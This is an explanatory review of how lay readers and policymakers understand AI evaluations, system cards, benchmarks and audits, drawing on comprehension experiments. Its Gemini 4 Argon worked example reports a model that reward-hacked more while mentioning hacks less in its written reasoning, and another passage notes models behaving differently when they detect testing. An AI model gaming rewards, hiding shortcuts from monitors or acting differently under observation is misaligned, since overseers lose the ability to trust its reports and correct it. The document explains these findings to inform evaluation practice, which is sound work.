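# Public Understanding of AI Evaluations and Audits, and Their Influence on Policy

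## What AI evaluations and audits report, and who is meant to read them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes, universities and private auditors run others. The published reports range from a single page to more than 200, and their intended readers include engineers, customers, regulators, legislators and the people a system affects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes evaluations and audits, especially those by outside parties, as an emerging pillar of AI risk management. How much they contribute to managing risk depends partly on whether readers understand the reports and whether the reports change anyone's decisions.

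### The main kinds of report

Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A mathematics benchmark, for instance, might consist of 500 problems and an answer key, with the score being the percentage of correct final answers. Engineers like benchmarks because they are cheap and quick to repeat, and companies quote the scores when they market a new model. Regulators use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk.

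A model card is a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format at a time when most models came with very little information about where they failed. The proposed card was one or two pages long and covered intended use, training data, test results for different demographic groups, ethical considerations and caveats. The same card was meant for a wide range of readers, including machine-learning practitioners, software developers choosing a component, policymakers who could learn how a system might fail people, and affected individuals who might use the card to pursue remedies.

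System cards are the much longer reports that developers publish with a major model, covering capability and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, covers safety tests before release, violations of the company's usage policy and a detailed assessment of whether the models behave as Anthropic intended. The results informed Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, counted 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for the previous model. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) compares six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some developers now put a summary at the front, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Cards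 from different companies are still difficult to compare, which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) attributes partly to the lack of a common structure, since most cards are PDFs or web pages.

An audit is an examination of an AI system or developer against stated criteria, by someone other than the team that built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper proposes audits that do both, with access to information that the company keeps from the public. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, so that readers could tell a check that relies on the company's own statements from one thorough enough to rule out serious deception.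 Company boards and executives would receive the full report, regulators would sometimes receive it, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more would be enough by itself, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Ordinary readers therefore have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

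An impact assessment reports the expected risks and benefits of using an AI system for a particular purpose, so one model may need several assessments. The examples in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) include biometric checkouts, licence plate detectors and an assistant for allocating housing benefit. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes the assessment. Readers may include compliance staff, regulators and members of the public.

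Some reports have almost no public readers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one kind, the risk summaries that developers send to a California state office under the law SB 53. Where no law applies, developers largely choose what to disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers reveal about their models, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 between the index's two most recent releases. Longer system cards therefore do not necessarily mean that developers as a group are disclosing more.

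### From publication to influence

For a published report to influence policy as its writers intend, someone with a say in that policy has to find it, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Any of these steps can fail. A legislator's aide may never hear that a system card exists, or may stop reading after the summary. An aide who reads the relevant page may misunderstand a percentage, or may understand it but distrust a company that reports on its own product. Brundage and colleagues consider that distrust reasonable, given how self-assessment has worked in other industries. Even an aide who is convinced may work for a legislator who isn't on the committee that handles the issue.

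If half of the potential readers dropped out at each of five steps, about 3% would remain. This loss matters more for public opinion than for official decisions, where a single well-placed reader may be enough. People can also skip steps. An official might act on a newspaper headline about a test without reading the report, or believe a result without understanding it.

Most research on the subject tests only one of these steps. In a comprehension test, researchers give participants the document, so the test cannot show whether anyone would have looked for it. A survey experiment, which gives respondents different information at random, can show that a safety finding changes opinions a few minutes later, but the respondents have no decision to make. Records of government decisions show what action was taken, but seldom how well the people involved understood the test results.

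Measured comprehension is the understanding readers show by answering questions or doing a task correctly, while self-rated understanding is how well they say they understood. The two can differ, because a reader can find a chart clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Attitudes are also distinct from decisions. Someone who reads about a failed safety test and then tells a pollster that the government should require testing has changed an attitude, or at least a poll answer, but not an official decision. Policy influence here means a change in an official decision that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the evaluation or audit report. This is hard to establish, because officials may already have been moving toward the decision before the report came out.

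### A worked example: Google's Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google published its safety findings on the model Gemini 4 Argon in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and in more detail in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The report is technical, with headings such as "CCL Assessment" and "TCL Assessment". Its section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, begins on page 90.

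One finding concerns reward hacking. During training, a program scores the model's work, and the model sometimes gets a high score by taking a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Models of this kind also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems. In one run that Google analysed, training also acted directly on this written reasoning. If the scoring penalises reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and training reinforces either behaviour.

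*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's results. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader given only the 61% figure would probably conclude that the model was cheating much less.

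If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the beginning of training would correspond to 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the beginning and about 80 at the end, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. The words that a monitor might search for also became much rarer.

To interpret these figures, a reader needs to know that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it does, and that training on the reasoning can make it less complete. The figures also measure different things: 61% and 26% are relative changes, while 36.4% is a share of hacks. None of them is the proportion of all tasks on which the model cheated. Google compared the run with a similar one in which it had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant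 in that second run. This is reasonable evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

Someone who sees only the last figure might just as easily make the opposite mistake and think that Gemini 4 Argon, the product, hides more than a third of its cheating. The figure comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model, which Google analysed to estimate the effect of training on the written reasoning. A good comprehension question would be whether the model took fewer shortcuts by the end of the run. A reader could wrongly answer yes and still report no trouble with the text.

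### What model cards contain in practice

The Gemini example applies only when the developer has published the figures a careful reader needs, which is not the case for most models on public repositories. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share AI models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a model card. These tended to be the more popular models, accounting for 90.5% of downloads.

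The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section of the card | Share of the 32,111 cards | Share among the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |

In the model cards that Liang and colleagues studied, developers mostly described how they had made the model. They usually left out the sections an outsider would need to judge it, and evaluation and limitations sections were becoming less common. Only 26.9% of evaluation sections discussed results, so around 4% of all cards did. These data predate the current generation of models, but newer cards have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety sections frequently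 consist of general disclaimers, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures they revealed.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed model cards increase downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, about as much as in the comparison group (2.4%). Downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

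The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within the three weeks after both. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference. Downloads also measure use rather than understanding. A fuller page may make a model easier to find or more reassuring to choose, even if no one understood the test results on it.

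### Why benchmark scores are hard to interpret

When a card does include test results, they are often benchmark scores, which are difficult even for specialists. The most basic problem is construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it, and nearly half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is firm evidence that a model can answer the questions in that benchmark, but weaker evidence that it can reason.

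Labels add to the confusion because different measures can share a name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists three that each report a "safety score". The term refers to strictly avoiding leaks of information in one, an equally weighted measure of personalised safety in another, and a weighted measure of medical safety in the third, so comparing 80% on one with 70% on another would be meaningless. A label can also be ambiguous within a single benchmark family. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", which is its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

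Scores also depend on how the tester ran the model, including the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the limit on answer length. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

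A score may overstate a model's ability. If the test questions were in the training data, which specialists call contamination, the model may have memorised the answers. Companies can also choose the conditions under which their models are tested. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. They also report that OpenAI advertised its o3 model's score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded, and that the funding was kept private until o3 was announced.

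*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that some recent models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. A good safety result may therefore reflect how a model behaves under observation, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

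## Tests of whether lay readers understand AI performance figures

Most of the direct evidence on how people without technical training read AI test results concerns classifier error rates, which are simpler than benchmark scores. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as defendants who are likely or unlikely to commit another crime. Studies published between 2018 and 2024 tested whether lay readers could find a classifier's errors in a table, apply a rule about those errors and recognise what a chart leaves out.

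### How a high accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose a developer builds a filter to catch requests for help with making weapons, and tests it on 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it lets through. A confusion matrix is a table that shows both kinds of error next to the correct results:

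| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless request | 40 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The filter is right in 958 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 95.8%. A filter that never flagged anything would be right in 990 cases and score 99%, but it would miss every dangerous request. Because dangerous requests are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how the filter treats harmless ones.

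Other figures from the table are more informative, but they have different denominators. The filter misses 2 of the 10 dangerous requests, a false negative rate of 20%. It flags 40 of the 990 harmless requests, a false positive rate of about 4%. Yet 40 of its 48 flags, or 83%, are mistakes. The developer could advertise the 4% while a critic quoted the 83%, and both would be correct. A reader who didn't notice that the 4% is a share of harmless requests and the 83% is a share of flags might think somebody was lying.

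The 83% also depends on how common dangerous requests are. If half of the 1,000 requests were dangerous and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 400 dangerous requests and about 20 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be mistakes. A test set with a much higher share of dangerous requests than ordinary use would therefore make the flags look much more reliable than they are in practice.

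### Reading a confusion matrix

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, tested whether people could read a confusion matrix. They used results for two groups of defendants in Florida from COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will re-offend. They first interviewed seven people from non-technical courses at a university and surveyed 102 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

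Terms such as "true positive" and "false negative" caused the most trouble. All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents struggled with them. One interviewee could not tell whether "positive" meant that the software had rated the defendant as high risk or that the defendant had gone on to re-offend.

The table's layout also confused respondents. About 54% of those surveyed were unsure which way to read the table, and 45% had trouble with its layers, for example by counting all the positives when the question was only about true positives. About 10% found it hard to compare quantities between the two groups. Some respondents blamed themselves, and one asked the researchers to "dumb it down for us regular folks". Another thought that whoever chose to present the data this way should lose their job.

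The researchers then ran an experiment with 483 people on the same website, none of whom had come across a confusion matrix before. Each participant saw one of five displays. One was a standard confusion matrix, and another was the same table with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the plain labels in a bar chart, a tree diagram or a flow chart.

Everyone answered the same 11 questions. Four asked for a number in the display, and four asked for a comparison between the groups or a percentage. The last three concerned new defendants, for example how likely the software was to label someone high risk if that person would not in fact re-offend. The average numbers of correct answers were:

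| Display | Finding a number (of 4) | Comparisons and percentages (of 4) | New defendants (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Table with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

With plain labels, participants answered about one and a half more questions correctly and took no longer. The labels helped most with finding a number, where the share of correct answers rose from 69% to 90%. The gain on comparisons and percentages was small enough to be due to chance. Even with plain labels, participants answered only 58% of the questions about new defendants correctly. Readers still have to choose the right denominator for those questions, as with the filter's 4% and 83%.

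The evidence for the flow chart is weaker. It was the only chart to beat the table with plain labels overall, by 0.73 of a question. But the researchers compared three charts with the table, and the result was not far past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The flow chart also did not do significantly better than the bar chart.

Participants did not find the flow chart easier to understand than the table with plain labels, possibly because it was unfamiliar. They rated it slightly lower for ease, though the difference could be chance. Plain labels had raised the average ease rating from 2.9 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Readers of the flow chart gave the most correct answers, but a designer who chose a display by asking readers which was clearest would have had no reason to pick it.

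These scores probably overstate how well ordinary readers understand performance figures, because participants earned a bonus for correct answers and could look back at the display as often as they liked. Someone reading a news story about an algorithm has little reason to work out a percentage.

### What a short lesson can achieve

Scores were much higher in *Numeracy and understanding of quantitative aspects of predictive models* (2018), a pilot study with 534 people, also from Mechanical Turk. It concerned models that predict medical outcomes, and participants received a short lesson before the questions. The lesson covered three concepts:

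- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model catches. The weapons filter's sensitivity is 80%.
- Specificity is the share of other cases that the model correctly leaves alone, which for the filter is about 96%.
- A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that indicates how precise it is. A narrower interval means a more precise estimate.

The researchers explained sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals with pictures and simple sentences about weather forecasts, so that feelings about illness would not affect the answers. Participants then correctly answered 95.9% of the questions on sensitivity, 93.1% on specificity and 86.6% on confidence intervals.

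Participants found intervals harder because they could read the numbers but did not always understand what they meant. They correctly answered 94% of questions about the numbers and 83% of questions about the general meaning. The researchers suspect that some participants assumed bigger is better, which is true of sensitivity and specificity but not of intervals, because a wider interval means a less certain result.

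The lesson may explain why these participants did so much better than those of Shen and colleagues, but the researchers did not test people beforehand, so the pilot did not measure how much anyone learned. The different questions and the participants' unusually high numeracy could also explain the better results. Their median score on a numeracy test was 7 out of 8, and people with higher numeracy got more of the pilot's questions right.

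The general public is less numerate than the pilot's participants. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, cites a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. About 40% could not work out 1% of 1,000. The pilot's scores therefore better reflect what numerate adults can do after a few minutes of teaching than what the public can do.

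### Understanding a fairness rule

Some audits go beyond reporting error rates and conclude that a system is fair. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know what the auditor means by "fair". In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) put three technical definitions of fairness into plain words and used two online surveys to test how well American adults understood them.

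The first survey had 147 participants and used the simplest definition of fairness, demographic parity, under which each group receives job offers in proportion to its share of the applicants. Participants read about a hiring manager, a manager giving awards to employees or a teacher giving lollipops for art projects. Scores were similar in all three scenarios, so the second survey used only hiring.

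Nine questions tested whether participants could apply the rule. In one question from the lollipop version, a teacher gives 10 lollipops to 100 children whose parents are artists, and participants had to work out how many must go to the 200 other children. The answer is 20. In the hiring version, participants had to say whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because the most qualified applicants may not be spread evenly between men and women.

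The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Two questions had four possible answers and seven had two, so someone who guessed every time would score about 4. The average participant was therefore a little less than halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The score seems to measure understanding. Participants who could explain the rule correctly in their own words averaged 7.7, while those who explained it incorrectly averaged 4.2. People who said they applied only the given rule averaged 7.1, compared with less than 5 for those who used their own ideas of fairness, alone or mixed with the rule. In the second survey, half of the participants said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas. Readers of a fairness audit may likewise interpret "fair" in their own sense rather than the auditor's.

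The second survey assigned 349 people at random to one of four rules, each with an illustrated example:

| Rule | What has to be equal for men and women |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who receive offers |
| Equal opportunity, false positive version | The share of unqualified applicants who receive offers |
| Equal opportunity, false negative version | The share of qualified applicants who do not receive offers |
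| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates |

The average score was 53%, which is not comparable with the 6.2 out of 9 because this time Saha and colleagues dropped questions on which people's answers did not fit the pattern of their other answers. Between four and eight questions remained, depending on the rule. Guessing would score about 38% to 44%, so the average participant did only modestly better than chance.

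The false negative version was the hardest. After adjusting for education, participants who read it scored 11 percentage points lower than those who read the demographic parity rule. Several wrote that they did not understand why the manager would fail to hire qualified people. The hiring scenario may therefore account for some of the difficulty, and people might more easily understand a false negative such as a tumour missed by a scan. The measurement was also least precise for this rule, because only four of its nine questions remained.

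Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school, but a high-school diploma alone made no difference. Saha and colleagues worry that the people biased systems are most likely to harm may also be the least able to argue against them.

Participants judged their own understanding poorly. In the first survey, those who were more confident that they could apply the rule tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match). In the second, confidence and scores were unrelated, although the typical participant agreed that they could apply the rule.

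### Approval without understanding

Participants who understood the rule less well also objected to it less. In the first survey, people who wrote that they disagreed with the rule had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. The second survey found a very weak link in the same direction, with a rank correlation of −0.11 between comprehension and liking the rule.

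Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule like it less because they can see its trade-offs, such as losing the freedom to choose the strongest applicants. Another possible explanation is that hurried participants tend to agree with whatever they read and also get more comprehension questions wrong. That could produce the weak association between understanding the rule and disliking it in the second survey, where participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I like the hiring rule". It explains less of the first survey's result, which came from opinions that participants wrote in their own words.

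Whatever the cause, the finding matters for anyone who uses polls to decide whether the public accepts an AI system or a rule for testing it. In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 42 of the 60 who do not understand such a rule approve of it, as do 18 of the 40 who understand it. Overall approval is 60%, even though most of the people who understand the rule do not approve of it.

The gap in this invented poll is much wider than the second survey would suggest, and one weak correlation doesn't justify dismissing public approval in general. But the headline figure would also be 60% if understanding made no difference to approval. A pollster can distinguish the two cases by adding a few comprehension questions and reporting approval separately for people who answer them correctly.

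### Reading more into a chart than it shows

Even readers who understand everything on a page may draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw a model's prediction of whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, together with one of four kinds of explanation. By the end, each participant had seen all four kinds:

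- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each health measurement overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied;
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the person's result;
- the full structure of the model, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the bar chart, one statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed how heavily the model relied on these measurements, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

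When the explanation contained the answer, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model structure. When it didn't, their best result was 39%, with the sentence, and guessing among the three options would give 33%. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

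Participants who did well on the answerable statements were no better at spotting the unanswerable ones. For the bar chart and the model structure, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than people who realised they could not.

Xuan and colleagues show that people can read too much into even a clear explanation, but their results don't fully support their conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they misread most. Participants over-interpreted the bar chart and the map, which they understood best, but not significantly more often than the model structure, which they understood worst. Only the sentence did significantly better than the others. Participants also saw just one unanswerable statement for each explanation, so its wording may have affected the result, and people taking a paid test may be reluctant to say that a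 question has no answer.

People also generalise too far from AI test results. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test a model on a narrow task, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about its ability to reason. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies how users who have seen a chatbot answer some questions infer how it would do on others, much as they would judge a human expert. If these inferences are wrong, a model that does better on every question can still be less useful, because people rely on it for questions it cannot answer.

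### What carries over to current AI reports

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested whether lay readers understand a real system card, the results of a dangerous-capability test, or the confidence intervals in such reports.

The closest recent studies did not test whether lay readers understand AI performance figures. In the experiment reported in *PatchLens* (2026), participants took a 13-item test on how language models work internally and then rated their own understanding. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) compared a visual guide to the uses and risks of facial recognition with a simpler baseline among 140 Americans. The guide scored 68 out of 100 for usability and the baseline 50, and more people found the guide's coverage comprehensive, but these opinions do not show that people understood it. The study of the *Impact Assessment Card* also measured usability,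 along with how well people completed a task.

Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards collect published test results, also wrote a plain-language guide for the public. They plan systematic usability testing but have so far reported only interviews, with generally positive feedback. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark, lists two of the problems described above among the risks to its own results: users might not understand the graphics, and the scores might appear without any indication of uncertainty. Its possible remedies include design studies with potential users and limiting the audience to people expected to understand the graphics.

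Some of the older findings probably apply to system cards. Unfamiliar terms are probably at least as big an obstacle, since headings such as "CCL Assessment" in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon mean even less to an outsider than "false positive". Percentages with different denominators are also common in these reports. Overgeneralising may be more of a problem than in the experiments, because benchmark names such as "reasoning" encourage it. Some readers have overgeneralised from METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

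The comprehension scores from these experiments are unlikely to carry over to system cards. Participants saw a single display or rule, while a reader of a system card may have to find the relevant result in 200 pages. The developer also selects the results in a system card, whereas a confusion matrix covers every case in a test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or on model configurations that the public cannot use. Outsiders could therefore understand these results without being able to check them.

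None of the experiments examined how lay readers interpret negative results from dangerous-capability tests. When a model fails to complete a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. A lay reader could easily take "we found no evidence that the model can do this" to mean "the model cannot do this".

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with a 3% rate would give none in 100 attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. The pilot participants had trouble with the meaning of confidence intervals, which suggests that many readers would miss this possibility even if the report gave the range.

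## Experiments comparing full reports with cards, labels and summaries

A reader who gets lost in a long report might do better with a short card, a label or a plain-language summary of the same results. Researchers have compared several of these formats, some measuring readers' understanding and others measuring their trust in an AI system or their choice of which system to use. A format that improves one of these outcomes can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

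### A card against a full report

Edyta Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs, who designed the *Impact Assessment Card*, ran the most direct comparison. The top of their card gives the system's purpose and its risk class under the EU's AI Act. Below that, a table lists each risk, the people it affects and measures for reducing it. Other panels list the system's benefits, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. The card also has contact details for complaints, any certifications and a QR code linking to the full report.

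The experiment had 235 participants in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, whom the researchers recruited to match the census by age, sex and race. Each participant wrote two emails, one after reading a card and one after reading a full impact assessment report on a different system. The two hypothetical systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in a supermarket car park. The report covered the same content as the card but at greater length.

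Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, recommending the system or advising against it. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to take the system out. Two members of the research team then scored each email from 1 to 5. The average results were:

| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with report (of 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
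| Email quality with card (of 5) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email with report | 2.61 | 2.95 | 1.57 |
| Arguments per email with card | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.34 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report (of 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card (of 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

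The gain in quality, about 1.2 points overall, is large. The average score for members of the public rose from about 2 to about 3, and the researchers' sample emails illustrate the difference. The writer of the sample that scored 2 mentions "significant risk" without naming any and asks the team to consider "re-implementation" of the checkout. The writer of the sample that scored 3 recommends the checkout, acknowledges worries about surveillance and privacy, and proposes making it opt-in for customers.

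The card helped professionals more than the public. Developers gained 1.4 points and compliance experts 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the public, so the gap between developers and the public grew from about 0.3 points to 0.6. Yet members of the public preferred the card by the widest margin, and their usability ratings rose the most, to 63, which is still slightly below the average of about 68 for products rated on this scale.

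### What the email scores measure

The result is more credible because every participant used both formats, which rules out differences between people as an explanation for the gap. The two scorers were also not told which format the writer of each email had read, and they agreed on 85% of the ratings before discussing the rest. However, the scorers belonged to the team that had designed the card, and an email that echoed the card's wording could have revealed the format.

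A bigger problem is that the scoring rules suit the card. To score 3, an email had to mention at least two risks and at least two measures for reducing specific risks, and the card's main table presents them in this way. The survey software blocked pasting, but a participant could retype a few lines from the table and do well. The rules rewarded relevance, clarity and a firm recommendation, but had no separate criterion for factual accuracy. Bogucka and colleagues also gave no comprehension quiz, so a participant who misunderstood how the checkout stores facial images could still have written a high-scoring email.

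Unlike a quiz, the task tested whether participants could find the relevant facts and turn them into advice, which a legislator's aide who reads a safety report usually has to do. Participants did this better and faster with the card. The experiment did not measure whether the card made people more likely to support a system, which would matter a great deal if a company wrote the card.

The result may not carry over to reports on advanced AI models. Members of the public took less than seven minutes on average to read the full report and write an email, so they either skimmed it or had far less to read than a 200-page system card. Replacing a document that long with a card would save more time, but the card would have to leave out much more. The supermarket systems were also familiar. Most people already have views on facial recognition and can write about privacy without learning much from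 the document, but few have views on whether a model's test results show that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

One developer found the card "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Several people preferred the report because it gave them more material for the email. Bogucka and colleagues do not consider cards a replacement for detailed reports, particularly when a company has to prove that it complies with the law.

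### Shorter and interactive model cards

Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues (2023), who showed people without expertise shorter and longer versions of a model card. Readers considered the longer versions harder to understand and interpret, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI system.

Readers may trust a long document more than a short one, either because they take length as a sign of diligence or because they suspect the short one leaves out something important. That would give a developer that cared more about trust than comprehension a reason to publish the longer card. Some systems deserve less trust, so a format that lowers trust has not necessarily failed. To judge a format by its effect on trust, researchers have to test it on both good and bad systems and see whether readers can tell them apart.

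A different approach is to let readers try the model. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) designed a card for a model that classifies the sentiment of text. Readers could type in their own sentences, upload their own data and see how well the model did on different groups of examples. The researchers interviewed ten experts about a mock-up, and then 20 analysts who use such models at work but have no training in machine learning.

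The experts criticised standard model cards as too technical, a complaint that some officials share. One said the cards read like a summary of an academic paper. Another expected the terms "precision" and "recall" to confuse laypeople, much as "false positive" confused readers of confusion matrices until researchers replaced it with plain labels. An ethics specialist thought even clear definitions would not be very useful unless readers had help understanding "why this matters".

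Crisan and colleagues conclude that interactive features can help analysts understand a model and encourage what they call productive skepticism, in which people question a model enough to decide when to rely on it. This is plausible, since someone who sees a model get their own sentence wrong learns of a weakness that an average score would hide. But the evidence comes from interviews, and the study did not test whether participants understood more. Trying a model could also mislead people, because a few successes are weak evidence of how it will do on other inputs. The approach does not suit tests of dangerous capabilities either, since a developer could not safely invite the public to try to get a weapon design from a model.

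Interactive cards and QR codes both offer a simple first page while keeping the detail available. Similarly, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue in *npj Digital Medicine* that model cards and graphical "nutrition labels" for health AI need links to more detailed information, and that designers should improve them through user testing.

### Machine-written summaries

Developers could also ask a language model to summarise a report in plain language, which would be much cheaper than hiring a writer. Guo, Sohn and colleagues tested such summaries in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025). They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary and had GPT-4 write six more for each. Some of the prompts emphasised a particular quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the original.

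The researchers recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded anyone who had medical training or had taken advanced biology courses. After reading a summary, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and main results. They also rated the summary and wrote down what they remembered of it.

Participants rated the machine-written summaries about as highly as the human-written ones for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Standard readability formulas, which mostly reflect word and sentence length, wrongly scored GPT-4's summaries as easier to read. Participants gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries GPT-4 wrote with instructions to be simple.

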